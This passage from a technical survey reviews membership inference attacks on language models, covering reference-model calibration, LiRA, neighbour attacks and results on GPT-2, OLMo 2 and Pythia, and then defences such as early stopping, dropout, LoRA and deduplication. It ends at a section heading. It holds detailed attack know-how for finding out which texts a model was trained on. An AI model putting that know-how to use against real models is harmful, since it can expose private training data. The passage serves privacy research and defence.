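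A compression program can also serve as the reference. An early attack on GPT-2 divided the logarithm of a text's perplexity by the text's size after compression with zlib. But compressed size is a crude measure of difficulty. On the matched documents of Banaei and colleagues, this attack had an AUC of 0.517, no better than the loss attack's 0.519.

Calibration also introduces errors. If a cliché was in the training data, both models predict it well and $\Delta$ is close to zero, so the attack misses it. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the scores of such easy members can overlap with those of hard non-members after the subtraction. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) adds that subtraction greatly raises the membership scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, which the loss attack would have correctly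 ruled out.

This probably explains a mixed result from Watson and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 images, calibration raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered its accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%. The calibrated attack identified some members more confidently but classified the remaining examples less accurately. To address this, *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration* proposes training a classifier on both the original and the calibrated score.

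### Many reference models

A second reference model, trained on different data, would give a slightly different estimate of each text's difficulty. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacker's task as removing every uncertainty except whether the text was in the training set. Training many reference models shows how much a text's loss varies for reasons other than membership.

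Carlini and colleagues' LiRA uses this variation by comparing the target model's loss on a text with two normal curves, one for reference models that trained on the text and one for those that did not. For classifiers, they replaced the loss with $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, because it follows a normal curve more closely.

Each reference model trains on a random half of a pool of texts, so the same set of models serves for every text in the pool. An attacker who meets a text from outside it would have to train new models, so Carlini and colleagues also give an offline version that uses only models that never trained on the text. Written in terms of loss, it computes

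$$z(x) = \frac{\mu_{\text{out}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x)}{\sigma_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of those models' losses on the text. The offline version measures how hard the text is without training, but not how far training on it would lower the loss. In their tests this sacrificed at most a fifth of the true positives at a 0.1% false positive rate.

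The numerator is ordinary difficulty calibration with an averaged reference. The denominator is new, and it matters because a loss 0.1 nats below the mean is strong evidence if the reference models differ by 0.02 nats, but almost none if they differ by 0.2. To test for low losses that arise by chance, *Leaky Students* (2026) treated each of eight reference models as the target and compared it with the other seven. None had trained on the candidate texts, yet the target tended to score higher where the models disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.33. A correction that also counted the places where the target did worse than the references reduced the correlation to 0.01.

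Ye and colleagues set each text's threshold directly from the observed losses instead of fitting a curve. With $N$ reference models, this method cannot set a threshold for a false positive rate below $1/N$, so 256 models are too few for a rate of 0.1%. LiRA fits a normal curve, which allows it to extrapolate to lower rates if the curve is accurate.

For language models, most of the benefit of reference models may come from subtracting their average loss. Carlini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models for 20 epochs on halves of a million-sentence Wikipedia collection. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the loss attack identified 0.1% of members, subtracting the average reference loss identified 1.1%, and full LiRA identified 1.4%. LiRA's lead was proportionally larger at a 0.001% false positive rate, where it identified 0.09% of members and subtraction identified 0.02%.

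Estimating a separate spread for each text takes many models. With fewer than 64, Carlini et al. got better results from one spread shared by all examples. Banaei et al. point out that with one reference model and a shared spread, offline LiRA ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does. This may be why Mattern et al. and Fu et al. use the name LiRA for attacks with a single reference model.

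As a partial substitute for the missing models, Banaei and colleagues divided each document's reference ratio by its standard error, estimated from how much the ratio varied from token to token. With the twin as the reference, this raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 3.8% to 8.8%, although the AUC rose only from 0.767 to 0.778. Dividing by the standard error corrects for noise within a document, but not for whole documents that one model happens to predict better than the other.

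### Comparing a text with its neighbours

The neighbour attack of Mattern and colleagues needs no model trained on similar data. It estimates a text's difficulty from the target's own loss on slightly reworded copies, called neighbours:

$$\Delta_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{target}}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

A model trained on none of these texts should predict the copies $\tilde{x}_i$ about as well as the original. If the target model predicts the original much better than the copies, it has probably memorized the exact wording.

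Mattern and colleagues made the neighbours by using BERT to suggest replacement words. They blurred BERT's internal representation of the original word to keep part of its meaning, because hiding the word completely could turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad". They then averaged the target model's loss over the 100 most suitable neighbours, each with one word changed. Using only five neighbours reduced the TPR at 1% FPR on news from 8.3% to 3.0%, presumably because the estimate of difficulty was noisier. Changing two words in each neighbour reduced it to 4.1%.

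According to Fu and colleagues, memorization creates a local peak in the model's probabilities around a training text, and the attack tests for such a peak by comparing the text with its neighbours. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* reports that Fu and colleagues' own attack, which also uses a reference model, needs about 42 passes through a model per text. Comparing one target model with one reference model takes two passes.

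Neighbours can also be too similar to the original. In a left-to-right model, every token before the changed word has the same loss in both versions, so the subtraction removes any evidence of memorization from those tokens. The loss on later tokens may also stay low if the model can still predict the memorized text despite the change.

In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) studied this trade-off in image classifiers. They fitted LiRA's "out" curve to the target's scores on neighbouring images instead of many reference models' scores. For one member image, lightly altered copies scored like a member, while more heavily altered copies scored much as the original did in models that had not trained on it. Close neighbours became more useful when they were scored with an early checkpoint of the target, saved before it had memorized much.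 Developers auditing their own models often have such a checkpoint, but outside attackers rarely do.

### Why a close match matters

A reference model helps only as far as it finds the same texts difficult as the target does. Suppose that on texts neither model trained on, the losses of both have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$. The variance of their difference is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

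Suppose also that training lowers the target's loss on each member by $d$ and doesn't affect the reference. Putting the new spread, $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, into the normal model's formula for AUC gives

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s\sqrt{1-r}}\right).$$

For a spread of $s = 0.5$ nats and a member signal of $d = 0.1$ nats:

| Correlation $r$ | Spread of the difference (nats) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
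|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 3.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 98% |

The loss attack alone would have an AUC of 0.56. A reference with a correlation of 0.5 doesn't improve on that, and one with a lower correlation makes the attack worse by adding its own noise. Even at a correlation of 0.9, differences between the models are typically twice the size of the signal. Most of the gain comes in the last few hundredths before the correlation reaches 1.

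These figures are illustrative. They assume normal distributions with equal spreads and the same signal in every member, but real members differ widely in how much the model memorizes them. The figures also depend heavily on the signal's size. With a signal of 0.5 nats, as in a heavily overfitted model, a reference with a correlation of 0.9 would already give an AUC of 0.94.

An attacker with a poor reference can do better by subtracting only part of the reference's loss. Under the same assumptions, the best fraction is $r$, which leaves a spread of $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r = 0.5$ this raises the AUC only from 0.556 to 0.565, so choosing the best fraction does not make up for a poorly matched reference.

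### Too little training, or too much

For a fine-tuned target, the natural candidates are the original pretrained model and copies of it fine-tuned on similar text. Apart from membership, a copy's loss on a text depends on three things: how hard the text was for the pretrained model, how much general learning about the collection has helped with it, and the quirks the copy picked up from its own training examples. The first is the same for target and reference, so it cancels. If the other two are independent, the remaining noise is

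$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{target}} - g_{\text{reference}}) + \operatorname{Var}(q_{\text{target}}) + \operatorname{Var}(q_{\text{reference}}),$$

where $g$ is the effect of general learning on a text's loss and $q$ is the effect of the quirks.

An undertrained reference makes the first term large. Fine-tuning on any set of hospital notes might lower the loss by 1 nat on a new note full of local abbreviations, but by only 0.2 nats on a new note in plain English. If the pretrained model were the reference, the first note would look like a member even if the target had never trained on it.

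Too much training makes the last term large, because an overfitted reference predicts some new texts badly for reasons specific to its own training set. The target trained on other examples, so it doesn't share these errors, and the subtraction adds them to the score.

Attack success should therefore peak when the two models have had about the same amount of training, and fall when the reference has had much less or much more. The best reference may have had slightly less training than the target, because near equal training the first term barely changes while the last is still growing. Watson and colleagues followed a similar rule and stopped training their reference models when validation accuracy peaked, before training accuracy did.

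### Equal perplexity is only a sign of a match

Mattern and colleagues expected their attacks to work best when the reference and target models had similar validation perplexities, and the results matched that expectation. But validation perplexity is an average, while calibration depends on the two models giving similar losses to each non-member text. Suppose a target model gives a football report a loss of 3.0 nats and a market report 3.8, while a reference model trained on more financial news gives them 3.8 and 3.0. Both models average 3.4 nats, but $\Delta$ is −0.8 for the football report and +0.8 for the market report, even though neither text is a member.

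A good reference model does not strictly need the same perplexity as the target. If its loss were exactly 0.2 nats higher than the target's on every non-member, its perplexity would be 22% higher, but subtracting the two losses would still remove all the variation in difficulty. The attacker would only have to move the threshold. In practice, models with different perplexities have usually learned different things, so a perplexity gap is still a useful warning.

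Watson and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in image classifiers. Their analysis assumes that the target and reference models are equally accurate on new images, but the target was right and the reference wrong on about 8–12% of those images. An attack that treated this pattern as a sign of membership would wrongly flag that 8–12% as training data.

Even models trained in nearly identical ways differ in their losses on individual documents. AI2's two runs with different data orders had almost equal average losses. But on documents that neither run had trained on, the differences between their losses had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats, about a third of the average effect of training on a document once. The standard deviation was 0.0286 nats between Banaei and colleagues' retrained model and its twin, probably in large part because general learning from the inserted documents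 affected some documents' losses more than others.

An undertrained reference from before the perplexity minimum can also have the same perplexity as an overfitted target from well after it. A more direct check is to compute $\Delta$ on a few hundred texts that neither model has trained on. The spread of those values is the noise that a member's signal has to exceed.

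## How closely must the reference model match the target?

Mattern and colleagues ran the first experiment to vary the match step by step, and found that it must be very close. They attacked fine-tuned GPT-2 models using references of different quality. Most of the benefit appeared only when the reference predicted new text almost exactly as well as the target did. Newer results on larger models are mostly consistent with this, although in one experiment a reference with no fine-tuning worked best.

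### Three grades of reference

The targets were copies of the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. Equal numbers of texts from the same sources served as non-members. Each attack used a single reference model with the target's architecture, of one of three kinds:

- the original GPT-2, without fine-tuning
- GPT-2 tuned on similar text that an attacker might plausibly find
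- GPT-2 tuned on the same source as the target, but on different texts

For the news model, the similar text came from other categories of the same news collection, such as health and entertainment, or from a separate news dataset. For the tweet model, it came from tweets that other researchers had collected to study depression or offensive language.

| | News: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Tweets: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Wikipedia: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
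|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.64 | 3.5% | 0.60 | 2.1% | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| Original GPT-2 | 0.76 | 4.2% | 0.75 | 5.7% | 0.54 | 1.2% |
| Similar text, first set | 0.78 | 4.9% | 0.81 | 6.5% | – | – |
| Similar text, second set | 0.75 | 4.8% | 0.77 | 6.6% | – | – |
| Same source | 0.94 | 18.9% | 0.89 | 13.9% | 0.90 | 11.7% |
| Neighbour attack | 0.79 | 8.3% | 0.77 | 7.4% | 0.62 | 2.3% |

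Tuning the reference model on similar text was hardly better than not tuning it. For news, the amount of text cannot explain this, because every tuned reference model was trained on 60,000 summaries. For tweets, it could be part of the reason, because the similar sets had only 20,000 and 25,000 tweets, while the set from the same source had 150,000.

Mattern and colleagues conclude that their neighbour attack beats reference models that a real attacker could train. This holds for every TPR in the table but not for every AUC. On tweets, the reference model tuned on the depression data had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the neighbour attack.

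The results for the tuned references are also best cases. The researchers trained each one for several epochs and kept the version that gave the most successful attack, which an attacker could not do without already knowing some members. Because they chose every tuned reference this way, comparing them with each other is still reasonably fair.

In the normal model of losses, the AUCs on news imply that calibrating with the original GPT-2 removed about half of the noise, and calibrating with the same-source reference removed more than three quarters. The same calculation predicts a TPR of 3.4% at 1% FPR for the loss attack, close to the measured 3.5%. But it predicts 9% with the original GPT-2 and 45% with the same-source reference, more than twice the measured figures, probably because the target and reference losses still differ greatly on a few non-members, which determine the threshold.

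At an FPR of 0.01%, which allows six false alarms among the news non-members, the same-source reference had no advantage over the original GPT-2. The attack caught 0.16% of members with either reference, while the neighbour attack caught 0.29%.

### Matching perplexity step by step

Mattern and colleagues studied the match more systematically by training reference models on text from the same source as the target's training data, for varying numbers of epochs, and using each to attack the same target. They measured each reference model's validation perplexity on the target's non-member texts. The targets had validation perplexities of 30.0 on news and 84.7 on tweets, while GPT-2 before tuning had 56.8 and 200.3.

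Attack success peaked when the reference model's perplexity was about the same as the target's. Large improvements came only near that point, and the reference-based attack outperformed the neighbour attack only when the reference matched the target almost exactly.

It is unclear why the improvement comes so late. If a reference picked up the target's general learning at the same rate on every text, and the other noise stayed constant, the AUC would already be 0.87 at a perplexity of 41, halfway to the target in nats. This estimate comes from fitting the normal model to the two ends of the news results (0.76 without tuning and 0.94 with the same-source reference), and it is well above the neighbour attack's 0.79.

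One possible explanation is that a reference first learns what all news summaries have in common, such as their length and tone. This would lower its loss on every text by about the same amount, which improves perplexity but removes no noise. Differences between texts would start to cancel only later, as the reference learned about particular subjects. This would also explain why tuning on other kinds of news helped so little. The experiment did not test this explanation.

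The experiment leaves three larger questions open. First, it varied the reference but kept each target fixed. If the match itself matters, the best reference for a target trained for eight epochs should be trained for longer than the best one for a target trained for two. Saving the targets and references after every epoch, then attacking each saved target with each saved reference, would show whether the best reference changes as the target trains.

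Second, perplexity and training length changed together. The best reference had about the same perplexity as the target, but it had also trained on the same kind and amount of text, probably for a similar number of epochs. Any of these similarities could have caused the peak. Comparing references that reach the same perplexity in different ways, such as one pass over many texts and several passes over fewer, would help separate their effects.

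Third, all the targets and references were 117-million-parameter GPT-2 models, so the experiment doesn't show how close the match must be for larger models or for references with a different architecture.

### Four levels of access to OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a model with a billion parameters. Their target was the retrained OLMo 2 1B, and the figures below are for inserted documents that it had seen only once. They compared attacks with no reference and with three references that increasingly resembled the target:

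- the public checkpoint from just before mid-training
- AI2's rerun of mid-training on the original data in a different random order
- the exact counterfactual, which is AI2's released twin of the target

| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Implied noise (nats) | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss attack) | 0.519 | 1.4% | 0.33 | – |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 0.06 | 87 |
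| Rerun | 0.745 | 3.7% | 0.024 | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 0.021 | 13 |

The implied noise comes from the normal model, with the effect set to the measured 0.0221 nats. The last column gives the number of document pairs a statistical test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the training.

The earlier checkpoint removed about four fifths of the noise, a larger share than the original GPT-2 removed on news, but its AUC was only 0.603, compared with 0.76 for GPT-2. The AUC was lower because one exposure during mid-training changes a document's loss so little that even 0.06 nats of noise hides most of the effect. The fine-tuned news model had a much stronger signal relative to its noise. How closely the reference model must match the target therefore depends on how much the target memorized.

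Using the exact counterfactual as the reference instead of the rerun added little. The order of the data accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the difference between paired documents. Much of the rest seems to come from the target's uneven general learning, which a reference that never trained on the inserted documents cannot cancel.

The last step seemed to matter more when the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document. The TPR was then 2.8% with the checkpoint, 8.2% with the rerun and 16.5% with the counterfactual. These figures are less stable than the AUCs because a few non-members determine each threshold.

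The result for the rerun is probably optimistic, because AI2 used exactly the same data for both runs, whereas an attacker would usually have to reconstruct it from a published description. The comparison shows that a different random order does little harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm an imperfect copy of the data would do.

Attackers can make up for a slightly worse reference model with a better scoring method. Banaei and colleagues combined the reference ratio with Min-K%, which uses only the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability (here the bottom 20%). The combined score reached an AUC of 0.779 with the rerun, slightly higher than the plain ratio achieved with the exact counterfactual, but only 0.626 with the earlier checkpoint. Dividing the checkpoint's ratio by its standard error lowered the AUC from 0.603 to 0.562, although it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from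 1.3% to 2.0%.

### When the untuned model is the better reference

*LoRA-Leak* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the original pretrained model is the best reference for a model fine-tuned with LoRA. The pretrained model is also the easiest reference to get, because a LoRA model can't run without it and publishers usually say which one they used.

The study compared three reference models for targets tuned on AG News for three epochs. The first was the base model itself. The second was the base model tuned on TLDR News, a dataset on similar subjects. The third was the base model tuned on text that the target generated when prompted with the first 16 words of TLDR News texts, following the self-prompting method of Fu and colleagues.

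Both tuned references improved some attacks, but they generally did worse than the base model. The strongest attack on Llama-2 used Min-K%++, a variant of Min-K% that also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives to each token. Its AUC was 0.735 without a reference and 0.765 with the base model, but the tuned references lowered it.

The base model was not always the best reference. For three other attacks on Llama-2, including Min-K% and the neighbour attack, *LoRA-Leak* reports that every reference raised AUC, by 0.067 to 0.127. The base model raised it by 0.067 to 0.105, so one of the tuned references apparently produced the largest gain.

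These results are consistent with those of Mattern and colleagues, because *LoRA-Leak* did not test a reference tuned on other AG News texts. Its tuned references correspond to the "similar text" rows in the GPT-2 table, where tuning also made little difference. On news, one similar-text reference was slightly better than the original GPT-2 and the other slightly worse, and only the reference tuned on the same source stood out.

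The studies differ a little on whether similar text helps. On tweets, both similar-text references beat the original GPT-2, by 0.02 and 0.06 in AUC. Part of this gain may come from Mattern and colleagues choosing the best epoch for each reference, which was not possible for the original GPT-2. The tuning method could also matter. LoRA trains few parameters, so a target may stay closer to its base model than after full fine-tuning, which would make the base model a better match. Neither study tested this directly.

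The OLMo results fit the same pattern. The earlier checkpoint, which corresponds to the base model, gives a modest improvement, while the rerun, which corresponds to the same-source reference, gives a large one. An attacker who cannot get text from the target's source may therefore do best with the base model, even though it is far from the best possible reference.

### How heavy overfitting undermines the base model

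The base model's advantage as a reference can also disappear as the target overfits. In *LoRA-Leak*'s ten-epoch runs on OAsst, the best attack using the base model as a reference initially beat the best attack without a reference, but fell behind as overfitting increased. On MedQA, the base model kept its advantage throughout.

*LoRA-Leak* attributes the change to the shrinking scale of the membership scores during fine-tuning. An invented example shows how this could happen to the loss attack:

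| Text | Member? | Base loss | Target loss | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training text | Yes | 2.0 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Difficult new text | No | 5.0 | 2.8 | −2.2 |

The target has almost completely memorized the easy member text, so its loss alone distinguishes that text from the difficult non-member. But the loss on the easy text could fall by only 2.0 nats, while general learning lowered the loss on the difficult text by 2.2. Subtracting the base model's loss therefore makes the non-member look more like a member than the actual member does. Once the target's loss is close to zero on nearly all members, their scores mostly stop reflecting differences in difficulty, and the subtraction reintroduces those differences.

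A same-source reference should reduce this problem. If it had learned as much about the difficult text as the target did, both would give that text a loss of 2.8 and $\Delta$ would be zero. The easy member would still have a clearly negative $\Delta$, because the reference would not have memorized it. The base model may therefore be an adequate reference early in training and a closer match necessary later, although by then an attacker may not need a reference at all.

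### References for pretrained models

Ideally, a reference model would be trained on text from the same distribution as the target's training data, but on none of the same texts. Such a reference is harder to find for a target pretrained on much of the public web because, as Duan and colleagues point out, developers who collect as much web text as they can end up with overlapping collections.

They tried eight public models as references for the deduplicated Pythia models, on six kinds of text from the Pile. The best reference overall was StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Stability AI. Against the largest Pythia model, using it as the reference gave AUCs from 0.512 on maths problems to 0.582 on general web pages, the highest of any combination. With the smallest GPT-2 as the reference, the range was 0.487 to 0.548.

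StableLM was not an obvious choice of reference model because its training data overlaps heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that it worked because it had trained on a much larger dataset and so predicted non-members about as well as the target did. They also suspect that the largest Pythia models had overfitted some members.

A reference can also resemble the target too much. One of the eight references was the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the original, non-deduplicated Pile. When the target was the deduplicated model of the same size, which had the same architecture and had trained on largely the same texts, the AUCs were between 0.476 and 0.503. If both models have memorized a text equally, the subtraction removes the evidence of membership along with the text's difficulty. When the target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same reference reached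 an AUC of 0.581 on scientific papers, the best result on that kind of text, presumably because the larger model had memorized more.

If the reference and target share training data, the attack can even rank non-members above members. When the reference was a version of SILO, whose training data included HackerNews discussions, the AUC on HackerNews was 0.398 for the smallest target. An AUC below 0.5 is what one would expect if the reference had memorized the discussions better than the target had.

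A reference model that works well for one target may not work as well for another. Duan and colleagues used StableLM as the reference for an earlier generation of OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and got AUCs of 0.510 and 0.488 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.579 for the largest Pythia model. They take this as further evidence that suitable references are hard to find. But these OLMo models were trained on at least eight times as many tokens as Pythia, so they may also have memorized less of each text, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of a poorly matched reference.

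### Do more references help?

An attacker without one ideal reference might try to combine several. In the variance formula for a fine-tuned target, averaging the losses of $n$ references trained in the same way changes only the last term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{target}} - g_{\text{reference}}) + \operatorname{Var}(q_{\text{target}}) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_{\text{reference}})}{n}.$$

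Using several references averages out the quirks $q$ that each picked up from its own training examples, but not the target's own quirks or any difference from the target in general learning $g$ that all the references share. If general learning matches perfectly and all the models have equally large quirks, going from one reference to eight reduces the noise by 25%, and going from eight to 64 reduces it by only another 5%.

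Hayes and colleagues saw diminishing returns of this kind when they attacked a 140-million-parameter model pretrained for one pass on 7 million texts. Their reference models matched the target about as closely as possible, since they had the same architecture and were trained on random halves of the same pool of text. LiRA's AUC rose by 13.3% in relative terms from one reference model to eight and by 7.6% from eight to 64. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

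With 64 references the AUC was 0.678, which implies about 0.63 with eight and 0.56 with one. Averaging alone should have produced a smaller drop, to about 0.67 with eight and 0.63 with one. The drop is probably larger because LiRA fits two normal curves for every text. With eight references, only about four have trained on a given text and four have not, so each curve is fitted to about four losses.

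An attack that relies less on its reference models can therefore do better when there are few of them. Hayes and colleagues also tested RMIA, which divides the target's score on a text by the references' average score and compares the result with the same ratio for other texts. With four references, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658.

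Neither attack reached 0.7 with any number of references. More references also cannot make up for a poor match. When Duan and colleagues averaged the scores from all their references for Pythia, the attack still performed poorly. The reference models split text into tokens differently, which may have made their scores hard to combine.

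## Does reducing overfitting reduce leakage?

A better reference model helps an attacker by removing noise, while developers can weaken the signal by training models to memorize less. Trying this also tests whether overfitting causes leakage or merely grows alongside it. If overfitting causes leakage, training methods should weaken attacks when they shrink the generalization gap, and not otherwise.

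### Stopping earlier

The usual way to limit overfitting is to stop training at the lowest validation loss. This avoids the worst leakage but doesn't prevent leakage altogether, because by then the model has usually improved much more on members than on held-out texts. For example, Ilić and colleagues identified 99.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate in the version of their fully fine-tuned Llama-2 that had the lowest validation loss.

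Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, compared stopping rules for classifiers and a small translation model. Membership advantage kept rising after test error levelled off, because the loss gap was still growing. When they stopped training at the best validation error, wider networks made fewer errors but leaked more. When they instead stopped every network at the same level of leakage, the wider ones trained for fewer epochs and still made fewer errors. A larger model therefore need not leak more if the developer stops training early enough.

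A developer could also stop training when a direct measure of memorization gets too high. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 texts. They counted a text as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value.

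Their warning signal is the share of short word sequences (n-grams of length four to six) that the model's output has in common with the true continuation. Texts that a model was about to memorize tended to score high an epoch earlier. The researchers stopped training once the average score passed 20%, and compared this rule with two changes to the training loss. One penalizes the model for becoming much more confident in an n-gram than the original model was. The other, Goldfish loss, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. These are averages over six models:

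| Method | Texts memorized | Task performance lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.44% | – |
| Stopping on the n-gram score | 8.29% | 7.80 |
| N-gram penalty | 5.45% | 4.95 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18 |

Stopping early more than halved memorization, but it reduced performance the most, probably because it also cuts general learning short. The study included no membership attacks. An attack can detect that a model was trained on a text long before the model can reproduce that text, so membership leakage may have fallen by much less than memorization.

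*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that early stopping prevents memorization. Its 165-million-parameter model, which generates text by filling in masked characters, produced near-exact copies of training text only when validation loss suddenly rose. But *JUMP* found strong membership leakage in a fine-tuned model of the same general type while held-out loss was still improving. Stopping when validation loss is lowest may therefore prevent copying without preventing membership inference.

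Task accuracy is not a dependable stopping rule either. In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, stopping based on task accuracy led to less memorization than stopping based on validation perplexity, but Ruan and colleagues found that it tends to select later checkpoints. They recommend choosing the most accurate checkpoint within a limited range of validation perplexity. This rules out extreme overfitting, but not the leakage that builds up before perplexity reaches its minimum.

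### Dropout and weight decay

Dropout provides a cleaner test because it can reduce memorization without shortening training. *LoRA-Leak* varied the dropout rate for Llama-2 7B while keeping the data and the three epochs fixed:

| Dropout rate | AG News: validation loss | Gap | Best AUC | MedQA: validation loss | Gap | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.099 | 0.059 | 0.764 | 0.952 | 0.024 | 0.779 |
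| 65% | 1.097 | 0.046 | 0.724 | 0.954 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| 85% | 1.096 | 0.033 | 0.686 | 0.955 | 0.016 | 0.736 |
| 95% | 1.098 | 0.014 | 0.610 | 0.959 | 0.009 | 0.691 |
| 99% | 1.108 | −0.003 | 0.553 | 0.970 | −0.006 | 0.602 |

At a dropout rate of 95%, the best AUC on AG News was 0.154 lower than without dropout, and validation loss was no worse. On OAsst the AUC fell from 0.724 to 0.611, with no change in validation loss. This is good evidence that memorization causes much of the leakage, since the models predicted new text equally well and differed mainly in how well they fitted their training text. A rate this high would severely impair most networks, but it was probably harmless here because dropout applied only to the small set of added parameters, not to the original model.

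Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, had almost no effect on leakage. *LoRA-Leak* tested four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1, and none of the best attack AUCs changed by more than 0.003. But weight decay didn't reduce overfitting either, so this result is not evidence against a causal link between overfitting and leakage.

The weight decay tested in *LoRA-Leak* was probably too weak to matter. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks every trained parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the strongest decay tested, that fraction is one in 100,000. Three epochs on 10,000 texts, at 16 texts per step, take about 1,900 steps, so the total shrinkage is under 2%. *LoRA-Leak* concludes that weight decay cannot reduce leakage in LoRA fine-tuning, but its experiment shows only that these mild settings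 did not.

### Training fewer parameters

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and in Ilić and colleagues' comparison on XSum it leaked far less. The difference was even larger at a stricter threshold of 0.1% false positive rate, where the attack identified 98.1% of members in the fully tuned Llama-2 and 4.3% in the LoRA version.

This comparison may exaggerate LoRA's benefit. Ilić and colleagues do not report validation losses, so the LoRA models may also have learned less about the news articles in general. The two Llama-2 models were trained with the same learning rate, although developers often choose a higher one for LoRA. A fairer test would compare models at equal validation loss.

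The protection LoRA offers also varies. When Ilić and colleagues tuned Llama-2 with LoRA on AG News, their attack had an AUC of 0.961 and caught 46.7% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 39.4% for a fully tuned GPT-2. *LoRA-Leak* also tuned Llama-2 on AG News, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, but its best AUC was 0.765. The stronger attack does not explain all of this difference, because subtracting the base model's loss gave an AUC of 0.844 in Ilić and colleagues' study and 0.705 in *LoRA-Leak*. Ilić and colleagues trained more parameters (LoRA rank 16, compared with 4) and joined short articles into 128-token passages, which gave the attacker more text to work with.

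Which parameters a developer trains can matter as much as how many. Each block of Llama-2 has "up" and "gate" layers that widen the model's internal representation of the text, and a "down" layer that narrows it again. *LoRA-Leak* left the up and gate layers untrained and raised the rank elsewhere to keep the number of trained parameters about the same. The best AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.620 on AG News, from 0.721 to 0.628 on OAsst, and from 0.775 to 0.654 on MedQA. Performance fell moderately on MedQA and very little on the other two.

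Training only the down layers on AG News reduced the AUC further, to 0.585, while validation loss rose from 1.098 to 1.110. A developer could therefore have removed about two thirds of the attack's advantage over random guessing with a 1% increase in perplexity.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text from the training data. The best evidence that it reduces leakage is indirect. Banaei and colleagues' attack was far more likely to detect papers that appeared eight times in a pretraining run than papers that appeared once, so removing the extra copies should make a paper considerably harder to detect.

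The average AUC over a whole dataset may barely change, as happened when Hayes and colleagues deduplicated C4. A more direct test would be to run the attack on the duplicated texts separately, before and after removing their extra copies.

Even after deduplication, fine-tuning for five epochs trains the model on every text five times. Removing only exact copies also misses near-copies, such as a hospital note that a doctor pasted into a later note and edited.

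### When regularization increases leakage

Tan, Mason and colleagues found a case in which regularization makes leakage worse. They added ridge regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that normally reduces overfitting, to a linear regression with far more parameters than training examples. They showed that a stronger penalty increases the advantage of the best attacker who sees the prediction but not the true answer.

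This happens because the attacker relies on predictions being more spread out for members than for new inputs. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.0 for members and 0.5 for new inputs. The best attacker's advantage then depends only on their ratio, 2, and equals 0.32. If a stronger penalty reduces the spreads to 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio rises to 3 and the advantage to 0.48. The penalty has shrunk both spreads, but it has shrunk the one for new inputs proportionally more. (These spreads are invented, but the advantages follow from the formula in the paper.)

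The result disproves any general rule that regularization protects privacy, but it may have little relevance to language models. An attacker who holds a text can compute a language model's loss on it, because each token is the correct answer for the tokens before it. In the regression, an attacker with the true answers could identify every member of the unregularized model's training set, because that model fits its training data exactly. Ridge regularization removes the exact fit, so it could help against this attacker while making the model more vulnerable to one without the answers.

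In the later study of logistic regression, where the attacker knew the correct labels, stronger ridge regularization reduced leakage. But Tan, LeJeune and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed penalty, the advantage of a simple loss attack approaches 1 as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of examples.

### Limiting each text's influence

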